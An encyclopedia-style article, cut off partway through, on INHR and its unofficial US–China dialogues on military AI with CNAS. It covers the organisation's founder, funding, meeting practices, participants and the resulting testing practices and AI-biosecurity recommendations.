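# INHR and its US–China dialogues on military AI

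## What INHR is, who runs it and who pays for it

INHR is a small nonprofit, registered in the United States and active mainly in Geneva, that brings American, Chinese and other experts together for unofficial talks about artificial intelligence in weapons and military systems. It runs these talks with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and says they began in 2018. INHR calls the series a "trilateral dialogue", in which the Americans are one party, the Chinese are another, and a mixed group from Europe, India, Russia and elsewhere is the third.

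Diplomats sort meetings of this kind into tracks. Track 1 talks are between governments. Track 2 talks are between private experts, often former officials, who cannot commit their governments to anything. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and private experts. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that American and Chinese envoys held their governments' first official talks on AI, a Track 1 meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, and that unofficial experts from the two countries held a Track 2 meeting in Thailand at about the same time.

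DefenseScoop did not name INHR as the organiser in Thailand, but two other documents point to INHR. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) says that a working group of its dialogue met in Thailand that same month. ("AIxBio" refers to the overlap between AI and biotechnology, including the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon.) Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* quotes one of DefenseScoop's interviewees as a participant in talks that Founders Pledge paid for. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, is INHR's only documented funder.

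The dialogues fit the Track 2 label, though not perfectly. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) describes the setting as "academic-to-academic" and lists the participants as academics and former officials. But an American participant who told DefenseScoop about an argument over acceptable error rates attributed a remark to "a Chinese official", and the American team met Pentagon staff before it left for Thailand. Founders Pledge treats this as normal. It says each side expects the other to brief its government afterwards, and that a successful Track 2 meeting may have to be Track 1.5 in practice, because talks have no effect if they never reach decision-makers.

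Much of the early discussion concerned lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). A working definition is weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, but the American and Chinese definitions differ. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the two sides used the term differently for a while and realized this only after both had written down their definitions. Even ordinary words caused trouble. Where an American said "system", the Chinese word might come out as "platform". The two sides had to settle the vocabulary first, because they could otherwise agree to restrict LAWS while meaning quite different weapons.

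### Legal form and other work

INHR says it is the US-registered parent of INHR-Geneva, but does not explain the Geneva body's legal form in Switzerland. The American parent is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donors can deduct their gifts. Cause IQ's *UNHR and UNHR Geneva*, a profile built from the organisation's tax returns, lists 2018 as the year of formation and Holland, Michigan, as the address. UNHR may be an older name. It suggests "United Nations" and "human rights", which would suit the rest of INHR's work, but neither the tax profiles nor the published biographies of INHR's president spell out the initials.

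INHR's mission statement on Lucido Data, another site that republishes tax returns, mostly describes work unrelated to weapons. INHR offers to help small and mid-sized states and NGOs get more out of the UN. It trains delegates on climate change, fundraising and women's participation, teaches negotiation to new members of the UN Human Rights Council, and says it has offices in Geneva, Brussels, Edinburgh and the United States. Dialogues between countries come at the end, where one sentence covers both AI governance and cooperation against drug trafficking.

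Outside sources confirm INHR's UN work. Swissinfo's *Small island states punch above their weight at UN Human Rights Council* describes INHR as a Geneva NGO that helps small island states and the least developed countries take part in the Council. More than a third of the 39 small island developing states have no permanent mission in Geneva. INHR helps partly by lending delegations law students. In the programme Michigan Law advertised for 2023–24, students took a weekly online class in the autumn on UN law, drafting and negotiation. In the new year, each worked remotely for a delegation without legal staff, reviewing draft resolutions and writing statements for it to deliver.

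None of this leads obviously to military AI. The link probably runs through the man who founded the organisation.

### Eric Richardson

Eric Richardson is INHR's founding president, and no public document names a co-founder. According to NCNK's *Eric Richardson*, a biography on the website of the National Committee on North Korea, he was a lawyer and diplomat at the US State Department until 2018, the year INHR was formed. He worked on China, North Korea, Libya, Tunisia, New Zealand, Israel and the Human Rights Council. ICAS's *Eric Richardson*, from the Institute for China-America Studies, adds that he led the American team at the Council from 2013 to 2016. He speaks Chinese and French. Before joining the State Department, he was a journalist and then a regulatory lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, where he sued the government over regulatory policy. He now teaches international law at the University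 of Michigan and at Berkeley, and in 2021 he published a handbook on negotiation.

Richardson seems to have supplied the text of both biographies, as is usual for such pages, so they are good evidence of the posts he held but weaker evidence of how much he achieved in them. His career still explains why INHR has an odd combination of small-state work and a Geneva base, which follow from his Council years, and a dialogue that follows from his China years.

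He also holds a post at PAX sapiens, a funder active in reducing nuclear risk. NCNK lists him there as a senior fellow responsible for China, and ICAS as a China programme coordinator. Neither biography mentions PAX sapiens funding INHR, and no published grant list shows it doing so. But Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) lists PAX sapiens as a co-founder, with Founders Pledge, of a consortium that pools money for work on nuclear dangers. INHR's president therefore works for a partner of Founders Pledge, INHR's main known funder. Such ties are common in a field this small, but they are relevant when one of these bodies praises another.

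### The money

INHR is very small. For 2023, Cause IQ lists no employees, income of $273,808, all from grants and contributions, and spending of $111,684. Richardson received $9,555. The only other person listed, T. Muthukumaraswamy, whose role is not given, received $930. For 2024, Lucido Data lists income of $281,000, spending of $319,000 and top pay of about $17,000. Spending nearly tripled in 2024, the year of the Thailand meeting, and exceeded income by about $38,000.

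One of the 2023 figures looks wrong. Cause IQ lists total assets of $273,808, exactly the same as income. Leaving debts aside, the two could match only if INHR started the year with assets exactly equal to its spending that year. A copying error is more likely, so the size of its reserves is unknown.

For 2018 and 2019, Cause IQ shows only Form 990-N, an electronic postcard open to charities whose income is normally $50,000 or less. INHR filed a somewhat fuller form for 2020 and 2021, then went back to the postcard for 2022. Flying retired generals and professors between continents is expensive, yet very little money seems to have gone through INHR's American accounts in at least three of the dialogue's first five years. The participants' own institutions, the Chinese hosts or the Geneva body may have paid, but the tax profiles don't show who did.

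The size of two grants is documented. The first is €115,000, about $125,000 at 2024 exchange rates, for a session on AI and biological risk that INHR organised with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). Founders Pledge lists it among grants that it "made or advised on", and explains elsewhere that outside philanthropists fund the advised grants while its managers choose and assess the projects. Its own Global Catastrophic Risks Fund probably paid at least part of this grant, since Founders Pledge credits that fund, in the same document as the list, with financing the AI–biology talks. The list doesn't date the grant, but it quotes the May 2024 DefenseScoop article as recent, and the AIxBio group first met that month, so a date in 2023 or the first half of 2024 seems most likely.

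Founders Pledge made the second grant, of $200,000, in 2025. It was for discussions of AI and biosecurity and of advanced AI, including the risks from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and artificial general intelligence (AGI). The grant was about 12% of the $1.68 million that the fund paid to ten grantees that year.

Founders Pledge may have made more than one grant to INHR. *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, which it published, mentions "targeted grants" and says that the support went partly to educating policymakers about AI and biological risk at the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, an intergovernmental conference on responsible military AI. It is unclear whether the €115,000 paid for that work. Founders Pledge describes the funding mostly in terms of biology and advanced AI, while INHR thanks it for having "enabled" the whole dialogue on AI and the military.

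Founders Pledge is very unlikely to have been INHR's only donor, unless it gave much more than it has itemised. If the €115,000 arrived in 2023 or 2024, it was less than half of INHR's income for that year. The tax profiles do not list other contributors.

The same charity's other grants give a sense of scale. The closest comparison is its funding for the US–China dialogue on AI run by the Brookings Institution, a much larger Washington think tank. The earlier sums below come from the undated list and the later ones from the 2025 report.

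| Convener | Earlier grant | 2025 grant |
|---|---|---|
| INHR | €115,000, AI–biology session with CACDA | $200,000, AIxBio and advanced AI |
| Brookings | $100,000, US–China AI dialogue | $50,000, joint briefings with the Hoover Institution |
| Pacific Forum | $200,000, US–China nuclear dialogue | $250,000, US–China–Russia dialogue |
| CNAS | none listed for dialogues | $250,000, AI dialogue with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |

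On these figures, Founders Pledge has given INHR roughly twice as much as it has given the Brookings dialogue. That doesn't rank the two, because the amounts are one donor's contributions to unpublished budgets, and because the $50,000 paid for roundtables and briefings for American officials, which cost less than bringing two delegations together abroad.

In its 2025 report, Founders Pledge calls its support for INHR "one of the most cost-effective approaches" to shaping international conversations about extreme risks where biology and AI meet. Founders Pledge is an interested party, and the report gives no calculation to support the claim and ends by asking for donations. In *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, the organisation also counts itself among the largest funders of backchannel diplomacy on such risks.

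Founders Pledge is more careful in its research paper, where it sets out ways Track 2 talks could work but says explicitly that it is not making a definitive case that they do. It also defends expensive meetings, arguing that good hotels and business-class flights may draw more senior people and that the useful conversations often happen at the bar, so a cheaper dialogue is not necessarily better value. That may well be right, but it means that cost-effectiveness has to be judged almost entirely on effects, which the 2025 report does not measure.

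### The partner institutions

CNAS, INHR's closest partner, co-hosts the dialogue, and its experts helped draft the AIxBio recommendations. INHR notes that CNAS does not endorse documents as an institution. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge*, a page for prospective donors to the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, lists both organizations as recent recipients of the fund's money. CNAS's grant is for a project on preparing for AI crises.

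Three more partners in the biology work endorsed its recommendations: Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy, the United Service Institution of India, and CECIDE, a trade and development organisation with bases in Guinea and Switzerland. CECIDE has the least visible role of the three. In its notice for a 45-minute presentation of the recommendations at the Palais des Nations in Geneva on 12 December 2025, INHR (2025) lists all three as co-sponsors, together with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The panel included Richardson, Zhang Weiwen of the Tianjin centre, Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins, and R. S. Panwar, a retired lieutenant general sent by the United Service Institution.

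CACDA's role is less clear. It is the only Chinese body named in these documents as having organised a session, and the only evidence is one line in the Founders Pledge list of grants. It is not among the 14 organisations that endorsed the recommendations in December 2025. Those 14 include three other institutions based in China, as well as Concordia AI, which works from China and Singapore.

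## How the meetings work and who takes part

Nearly everything outsiders know about what happens in these meetings comes from two Americans, Jack Shanahan and a former senior US official who spoke to DefenseScoop anonymously. DefenseScoop quoted no Chinese participants. Both Americans gave interviews in May 2024 before flying to Thailand for the next meeting, so they were recalling earlier meetings and describing plans for that one. They asked DefenseScoop to hold the story until the meeting ended.

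The article never names INHR, but strong evidence suggests that it describes INHR's dialogue. INHR and Founders Pledge documents link the two, and CNAS reposted an excerpt of the DefenseScoop article on its website, where it lists Shanahan as an adjunct senior fellow. The anonymous official described a nearly finished set of testing guidelines with a part on investigating accidents, and the INHR/CNAS dialogue completed such a document in December 2024. The funder, country and month also match, so the article is very unlikely to describe another US–China group.

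### From choosing a theme to briefing officials

The group works on one main theme for a few years at a time. According to DefenseScoop, an unnamed expert proposed AI as a topic "for the series" around 2018, which suggests that some kind of talks were already under way. By about 2020, when Shanahan joined after leaving the Pentagon, the participants were writing shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. They then turned to test and evaluation, which means checking before and during use that a system performs as intended. That order makes sense because the two sides need to agree on which weapons they mean before they can agree on how to test them.

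AIxBio, which the group took up in May 2024, was a bigger change of topic. The former official said the group chose it because biological design tools, which are AI models that can propose new proteins or chemical compounds, had become usable alongside chatbots, and a terrorist might use the two together to make a weapon. Funding probably also played a part, since Founders Pledge paid for a session on the subject.

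A different organisation may have run the early phase. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva mediation body, held a two-year consultation with Chinese, American and international experts, in person and online, which produced a draft *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*. The Centre doesn't mention INHR, but the subject matches what Shanahan remembered, and the Centre describes its participants in almost the same words that CNAS later used for those in the INHR/CNAS dialogue. If these were the same talks, that would help explain how they kept going in years when so little money passed through INHR's American accounts.

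Before going to Thailand, the American team took its plans to Pentagon officials who work on policy and emerging technology. Founders Pledge says governments sometimes use such contacts to test ideas. Officials suggest that the private experts float an idea, and the officials raise it formally only if the other side reacts well. Neither of DefenseScoop's interviewees said that the Pentagon had done this.

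The meetings are closed. Participants work through case studies, role-playing exercises and draft text. Founders Pledge reports that in US–China dialogues generally, Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more candidly outside them. It says these dialogues usually cost $100,000 to $300,000 per session. At that price, INHR's entire 2024 spending would have covered one to three sessions, so much of the work presumably happens online or at other people's conferences.

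Drafting the documents takes far longer than the meetings do. According to CNAS, the testing document took nearly two years of discussion and revision, which implies that work began in early 2023. The Americans went to Thailand hoping to finalise it, but the group needed seven more months. The AIxBio recommendations took about 19 months from the working group's first meeting to publication.

INHR says that members of the working group took part as individuals and that the recommendations don't necessarily reflect everyone's views. Organisations endorsed the final version, so a reader can't tell which of the Chinese or American experts agreed to a given sentence.

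Afterwards the American team was due to return to the Pentagon to discuss the results. The former official said that retired officials also tell old colleagues about the meetings informally, over a beer, and hoped that "the same thing happens on the Chinese side". The official expected some of what was said to reach Beijing through Chinese intelligence.

### Known meetings

The starting date below comes from INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), a notice for a public event at the UN. The other dates come from INHR's documents, CNAS and DefenseScoop.

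| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Not given | The dialogue begins |
| About 2020 | Not given | Work on definitions and a code of conduct |
| Early 2023 to December 2024 | Mostly not given | Work on the testing document |
| May 2024 | Thailand | Talks on the testing document; the AIxBio group meets |
| May 2024 | United States and online | The AIxBio group meets |
| 2025 | Geneva | The AIxBio group meets experts at the AI for Good Summit and the Biological Weapons Convention |
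| 2025 | Shanghai | The AIxBio group meets experts at the World AI Conference |
| 4 September 2025 | Geneva | Public panel on autonomous weapons |
| 12 December 2025 | Geneva | Public presentation of the AIxBio recommendations |

This list gives both a month and a country for only one closed meeting on military AI, the one in Thailand. There must have been others, but their number is unknown.

### The Green-Land and Blue-Land exercise

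The former official said that the Chinese participants initially wanted to discuss broad principles, and that role-play persuaded them to go further. In one exercise, a weapon belonging to one country hits another country's plane and kills the pilot. The organisers called the countries Green-Land and Blue-Land so that nobody had to play the United States or China. The side that fired then has to convince the other that the strike was unintentional and resulted from an algorithmic error.

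A government's excuse for shooting down a plane is worthless as evidence that it didn't mean to, because a government that had done it on purpose would offer the same excuse. In a tense relationship, the victim's side will assume intent. Having signed a principle beforehand doesn't help much, because a careless or hostile government could sign it as easily as a careful one.

Evidence that existed before the accident might help. If Green-Land had already explained how it tests such weapons, and had kept records of the tests, it could point to something that takes real effort to produce and is hard to invent overnight. The former official concluded, roughly, that neither side can prove a death was an accident without a great deal of earlier work on safety standards and openness about the technology. In the official's account, the exercise was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese" and moved the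 talks from principles to procedures.

It also raised the question of who would investigate an accident. The former official pointed out that China would be unlikely to let the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, examine an accident involving a Chinese weapon, and that Washington would be no more willing to let in Chinese investigators. Yet each side would want to know that the other had found the cause and kept the weapon out of service until the problem was fixed.

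The group's answer is in *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), the full text of the testing document. In one item, the group asks governments to consider standards for investigating serious incidents, including which incidents should count and whether an investigation should go beyond national jurisdiction. The item also allows for protecting classified information about the weapon. This is an advance on a statement of principle because it identifies what the two governments would have to negotiate. But the exercise's central difficulty remains, because the test records most likely to convince Blue-Land are also the ones that Green-Land is most likely to classify.

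The claim that the exercise changed Chinese minds rests on one American's account, though the later documents are procedural, as this account would predict. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) offers some outside support. It predicts that the most productive talks on military AI will be unofficial and focused on practice, and describes simulated conflicts as especially valuable. But the article appeared less than four weeks after DefenseScoop's and uses very similar language, so it may be repeating the participants' assessment.

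### Disputes over words and error rates

The mismatch between "system" and "platform" that Shanahan described could have mattered a good deal in a document about testing. In military English, a platform is usually the aircraft, ship or vehicle that carries the equipment, while a system can include the sensors, the software and the weapon. A promise to test every platform might therefore leave out the algorithm, the part that went wrong over Green-Land. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* distinguishes the two terms and calls for militaries to test an AI system's components, the whole system, and how these work with any existing platform.

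An argument over acceptable error rates went worse. The former official told DefenseScoop that a Chinese participant said a 75% safety level was needed, and the Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was really acceptable. The participant asked what that would cost: "One dead American?" The former official said twice that the participant may have been joking, but remembered the exchange as contentious.

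The remark is very weak evidence of Chinese policy. It is one person's recollection of what could have been a bad joke, and the percentage has no clear meaning without knowing what it counts. A weapon that kills the wrong person one time in four is far worse than one that misses its target that often. The story does show why agreeing on a number would be hard, and the finished testing document doesn't contain one. Its standard for military systems that include generative AI is that errors in critical functions stay within "negligible limits", which whoever tests the system must specify.

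### Who takes part

INHR lists experts from 13 countries in its "trilateral" dialogue. The third party, alongside China and the United States, is made up of experts from 11 countries: Denmark, France, India, Ireland, Korea, Norway, Poland, Russia, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. INHR describes the experts as retired generals, diplomats, subject specialists and people from the private sector, and says more countries are welcome.

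Most of the international group's 11 countries are treaty allies of the United States (seven, if "Korea" means South Korea), so the group is not neutral between the United States and China. It also includes Russia, which is unusual for a dialogue co-hosted by an American think tank, and India, which has its own disputes with China. None of the countries is in Africa or Latin America, although the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue included Latin American experts in its consultation.

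Shanahan is the best-known American participant. Before he led the Joint AI Center, he worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse images with AI, which could help with targeting. That experience gives him unusual standing to discuss what goes wrong when a military adopts AI. He told DefenseScoop that he had plenty of other work but was attending because weapons and nuclear command were too important not to discuss.

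Other names come from the UN event of 4 September 2025, a lunchtime panel for diplomats attending the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, the forum in which states discuss possible rules for such weapons. Richardson was to moderate. According to INHR, every speaker had taken part in its dialogue:

- Zhang Ling, a retired associate professor at the National Defense University, which belongs to China's military
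- Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- R. S. Panwar, the retired Indian lieutenant general who also joined the December panel on biology
- Iben Yde, who works on international law and new technology at Rethink Advisory in Denmark
- Lauren Kahn, a senior research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington

The dialogue is unofficial, and none of the five is listed as a serving officer or government negotiator. But Kozyulin works for part of Russia's foreign ministry, and Zhang used to work for part of China's army. Both speak as individuals, so they can't bind Moscow or Beijing, though their governments may still be interested in what they say.

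### Spying, leaks and closeness to the state

Critics worry that China uses such meetings to gather intelligence. The former official didn't dispute this and assumed that every meeting included somebody with that job, but replied that the Americans want to convey information and that a report sent through Chinese intelligence may arrive faster. Founders Pledge makes a similar argument, even though one of its interviewees called some unspecified dialogues "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. If an American tries to reassure Beijing by explaining how the Pentagon tests its weapons, an intelligence officer who reports the explanation is helping the Americans.

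That works for things the Americans mean to say, but it doesn't cover what they let slip or stop an officer from using the meeting to cultivate a source. Shanahan replies that he goes into every meeting "with my eyes wide open", which is sensible but isn't a safeguard. Founders Pledge offers more practical advice. It recommends warning participants that the people across the table may have several roles, putting some topics off limits, keeping governments informed and debriefing everyone afterwards. INHR's American team did inform the Pentagon, but whether it follows the rest of this advice isn't public.

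The dialogues can also spread false information. A delegate who exaggerates a country's military AI might push the other side to speed up its own development, which would defeat the purpose of meeting. Founders Pledge suggests demanding evidence and comparing claims across several dialogues, but admits that coordination between dialogues is ad hoc and very limited.

Another risk is that participants leak sensitive AI knowledge, which a careful agenda can make less likely. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes that participants might reveal how to build a more dangerous system or how capable their country's systems already are. The safest topics are those that experts can discuss using public information, including good practice for developers, lessons from regulation, possible "red lines" and how an AI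 accident could happen. Some technical safety research is also fairly safe to share, such as methods for detecting when a system behaves abnormally. Methods that make a system both safer and more useful are riskier to share, because they could also make a rival's systems more useful.

Most of the dialogue's work on testing looks acceptable by this standard, because two delegations can discuss whether to retest a weapon before sending it somewhere new without mentioning any particular weapon. The danger comes from using real examples. Guest and Williams point out that a country that reveals a weakness in its AI shows rivals where to strike, so disclosing the real error rate of a weapon in service would be a serious leak. The argument about 75% avoided this risk only if nobody brought actual figures.

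AIxBio is harder to discuss safely. Guest and Williams advise against sharing technical details of tests for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of how to build a biological weapon. Testers often have to find ways to make the model as dangerous as it can be, so describing the test reveals part of the method. The choice of topic can also be sensitive. If one delegation insists that AI-designed bioweapons deserve priority, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its rival has seen new capabilities. The working group's published recommendations cover only policy, which is safer, but nobody outside knows how technical the discussions became. Guest and Williams deliberately leave out espionage against participants, so following all their advice would still not resolve the first objection.

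The last complaint is that the Chinese participants aren't independent. Founders Pledge largely concedes this, saying that the participants inevitably attend with the Communist Party's permission and that many have close ties to the state. But it argues that those ties are useful, because foreign charities have few ways to influence policy in China and an expert whom officials trust can take an idea to them directly.

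This makes such people worth inviting, but it also means that their agreement may not reflect their own views. A Chinese expert who accepts a sentence about testing may believe it, may have permission to accept it, or may know that it doesn't commit China to anything. The Americans, who visit the Pentagon, aren't fully independent either, but they can criticise their government's position in public at much lower risk. Agreement at the meetings is therefore better evidence of what Beijing will tolerate hearing than of what Chinese specialists would say if they could speak freely.

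## What the talks produced

INHR and CNAS have published two documents from their dialogue: the model practices for testing military AI, completed in December 2024, and the AIxBio recommendations, launched in Geneva a year later. An older draft code of conduct probably came from the same talks when they had a different host. Private experts wrote all three, so no government has to follow them. Their value depends on whether a willing government could work out from the text what to do.

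### The draft code of conduct

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue set out to learn whether experts from the countries with the most advanced military AI could agree on limits to it. Some of the experts had already taken part in UN conferences on autonomous weapons, and the Centre hoped they would drop their public positions in a more discreet setting. It also thought time was short, because limits would become impractical once militaries used such systems everywhere.

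The experts reached a narrow agreement. *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, a short notice from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, reports that they thought "considering restrictions such as those outlined" in the code could make these systems safer and reduce the likelihood of escalation and of accidental or intentional use. An expert could accept that and still reject every restriction in the draft. The Centre's announcements don't list the restrictions, so they don't show whether the code would have banned any weapon. They also give no date and name no endorsers.

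The code probably belongs to an earlier phase of the INHR/CNAS dialogue. The subjects and participants overlap, and CNAS later used the Centre's wording to describe the purpose of the testing document. Both say the aim is to see whether experts can agree on principles for "weapons and related military systems with significant AI components". Two organisations are unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently. But somebody could have reused an old text for a new project, neither the Centre nor INHR mentions the other, and the international delegations differed slightly.

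If these were the same talks, the participants finished the code between about 2020 and early 2023, when work on testing began. The dialogue that INHR says dates from 2018 would then include years when somebody else was the host.

The Centre was looking for "principles and limitations", and CNAS for "principles and practices". The change from limitations to practices is in one sense a retreat, since a test doesn't forbid anything. But a limit on weapons requires each military to give something up, whereas good testing is in its own interest because, as the former official told DefenseScoop, nobody wants a weapon to do something it wasn't meant to do.

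### The 22 model practices

CNAS says American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed the testing document. Russians attended earlier meetings, but CNAS doesn't list them among those who completed it. CNAS describes consensus as the goal but doesn't say whether everyone accepted every item. The fuller wording is in *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, which is undated but matches the CNAS summary item by item. Neither version names an individual author or an endorsing organisation, so it is unclear which Chinese institutions, if any, endorsed the document.

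Ordinary software follows rules that somebody wrote. Testers can check its behaviour against those rules, and it should behave the same way next year if nobody changes the program. A machine-learning system learns its rules from data, and often nobody can read them. Testers have to try it on examples and hope that the examples resemble real use. A military drone trained to recognise tanks from summer photographs may do very well on more summer photographs and then fail in snow, and nobody could have found the problem by reading the code.

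CNAS lists further differences. Developers update AI systems often, some systems continue to learn in service, and an enemy can attack the training data or the model itself. The group's main conclusion is that testing has to run from design to retirement, because one big test before delivery isn't enough. The US Department of Defense describes similar problems in its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which warns that "black box" components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios and lists problems with the realism, availability and security of data.

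#### Design and development

Ten practices cover the period before a system enters service, and several of them concern the quality of the evidence. Test data should come from conditions close to those the system will meet. This is difficult for weapons because militaries have few chances to collect data on enemy targets, and the enemy tries to stop them. The group accepts synthetic data as a supplement if testers can vouch for where their data came from. Test plans should also state when testers will rely on simulation and how they will check the simulation.

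The group also wants testers to find out whether operators can supervise a system under operational conditions, so that human commanders remain responsible for targeting. The US Department of Defense concedes that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature, so a military could sincerely accept this practice and still not know how to carry it out.

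Commanders and civilian leaders should receive the test results in a form that helps them oversee the system. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, 2024), a summary of a panel at the REAIM summit in Seoul, also treats this communication as key to informed decisions about risk. For example, a commander who hears only that a drone passed its tests won't know that it wasn't tested in snow.

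The practice on retesting is the clearest of the ten. Militaries should test a system before and after they deploy it, and again before every redeployment to a different operational environment, until they retire it. So the drone that learned from summer photographs needs another test before it goes north. The later tests may be less thorough than the first, but the group doesn't specify a minimum. It also doesn't define a "different" environment. New camouflage in the same valley could confuse the drone as badly as snow, but a commander might not consider that a redeployment. The gap is partly filled by a later practice, under which militaries should analyze hazards again when the operational environment changes significantly.

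Large language models get a practice of their own, in which the group picks out three techniques for special attention:

- Reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones that rate well. Raters may prefer an answer that sounds right to one that is right.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. It changes the model, so results from before the change may no longer hold.
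- Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents before it answers. Its behaviour then depends partly on those documents, which an enemy might plant or alter.

These reasons, which the group doesn't give, explain why a language model that did well in a laboratory might do badly in a headquarters.

The standard of "negligible" errors in critical functions is demanding if testers take it seriously. When a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 error-free trials in conditions that match real use. After a significant update, the tester may have to start again. A lax military could instead count a higher error rate as negligible.

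#### Deployment

Five practices deal with systems in service. Test plans should identify the errors that could be catastrophic, especially in strategic command and control, and describe how to prevent, detect and fix them. Red teams, which attack the system and its designers' assumptions, should look for errors that nobody predicted. Plans should also specify who may update a model in the field, including the role of the tactical unit using it, and how to manage the data the model collects there.

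The hardest case is a system that continues to learn after deployment. The group accepts that this can steadily improve performance, but warns that the system may drift into untested states and that it becomes easier to attack. An enemy who knows that a drone learns from what it sees might, for example, show it decoys until it ignores real targets.

For systems that keep learning in the field, the group asks for "special care", above all with lethal weapons, and for corrective action when performance falls short. It doesn't ban such learning or require militaries to freeze lethal systems between tests. This fits poorly with the rule on retesting, because a weapon that learns every day can become different from the one that passed the test, even if it is never moved. The group wants testers to check that systems can roll back after an error, but it doesn't make this a condition for letting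 them learn.

#### What governments should do

The remaining seven practices are for governments. They should draw on civilian standards from bodies such as ISO and IEEE, share lessons with each other, and consider what role the UN should have and which practices could become legally or politically binding. Until states have more experience, the group wants them to follow the precautionary principle and approach these systems with "caution, pause, and review". Read literally, that might justify halting a deployment, but the group doesn't say what should trigger a pause or end one.

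### An accidental killing under the incident practice

The group's proposal on "high consequence incidents" covers exercises and operational deployments. It is better suited to a peacetime accident between rivals, for example, if a Green-Land drone patrolling disputed waters mistook a Blue-Land patrol boat for a target and killed a sailor. It wouldn't help much in open war, when the weapon is meant to kill enemy soldiers.

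Governments would first have to decide whether this counts as an incident. The former official suggested to DefenseScoop that an incident might be a death or the loss of a major asset, from a tank to a ship. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* leaves the threshold blank for governments to fill in. A sailor's death would surely meet it. If an operator had stopped the drone at the last second, the case might not qualify, although the fault would be the same and the case would be easier for both governments to discuss.

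If Green-Land investigates the incident alone, Blue-Land receives a report from the country under suspicion. If Blue-Land takes part, it will want the drone's logs, the model and the test records, which Green-Land may not want to share. Blue-Land may also not want to hand over its own evidence, such as radar data and the damaged boat. The group doesn't choose between national and wider jurisdiction, or propose a neutral investigator.

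Secrecy makes a joint investigation even harder, and the group leaves governments to decide who may see what. CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), a study from a Canadian think tank, offers cautious hope about this kind of problem, citing a project in which Britain and Norway worked out how to verify the dismantling of a mock nuclear warhead. But a model is a file rather than a physical object, so Green-Land could show the investigators a different version from the one that was flying that day. The group doesn't go into this sort of detail, but depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of each version before deployment might help, since it would expose a later change without revealing the contents.

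If investigators found a fault in a weapon, the former official wanted it kept out of the field until its owner had fixed it. The written practice is weaker because it mentions "mitigation and remediation procedures" but does not require grounding. This matters more for software than for most equipment, since hundreds of other drones may be running the same model. Green-Land faces no consequence if it refuses to ground them, or to investigate in the first place. The group asks governments to consider what enforcement mechanisms, "if any", might be appropriate.

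The practice is also of little use in the first few hours, when Blue-Land is deciding whether to retaliate. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing channel between the two governments, with shared definitions, regular exchanges of information, procedures for reporting incidents to each other and a joint review after each incident. They would adapt existing defence channels, including a telephone link, to cover military AI. They cite the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, an existing US–China arrangement, as evidence that such talks can last when they are regular and narrow. Such a channel would give Green-Land a contact to call but wouldn't settle who may inspect the inside of the drone.

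### The AIxBio recommendations

INHR's experts developed the 20 recommendations with help from experts at CNAS, which is not listed as an endorser because of its policy on endorsements. *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025), INHR's invitation to the Geneva launch, describes the recommendations as combining views from biology, technology, diplomacy, law and the military.

INHR limits the recommendations to harms that could have a global impact, and to highly capable models that are either general-purpose or trained on biological data for biological tasks. A glossary distinguishes biosafety, which is about accidents, from biosecurity, which is about theft and misuse. The distinction is useful in a US–China text because Chinese normally uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The former official had expected the new theme to include chemical weapons, but they appear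 only in the heading of the last group of recommendations.

The first three recommendations concern training and awareness. The most unusual is for investors to provide biosecurity training to AI startups as a condition of funding, which would reach companies before they have a product to regulate.

#### Testing models and releasing them

Recommendations 4 to 11 cover safety evaluations and industry practice. INHR recommends that governments work with companies on standards for testing models before release, and on "responsible scaling" programmes, in which developers link safeguards to the capabilities a model has reached. For biological models, it suggests that risks could be assessed before development even starts. It cites the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct, as a precedent. Since nobody can test for everything, it wants governments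 to start by testing for the worst harms.

INHR also says governments should oversee red-teaming of these models or be able to do it themselves, along with "blue-teaming", which means fixing what the red team finds. In biology, testing can itself create the danger, because the surest way to learn whether an AI-designed pathogen works is to make it. INHR asks for precautions against this and suggests safe substitute experiments. Those give a less certain answer, and INHR doesn't say how much doubt should delay a release. It also says testers should look at models, robots and other tools in combination, which makes sense given the working group's original worry about chatbots and biological design tools.

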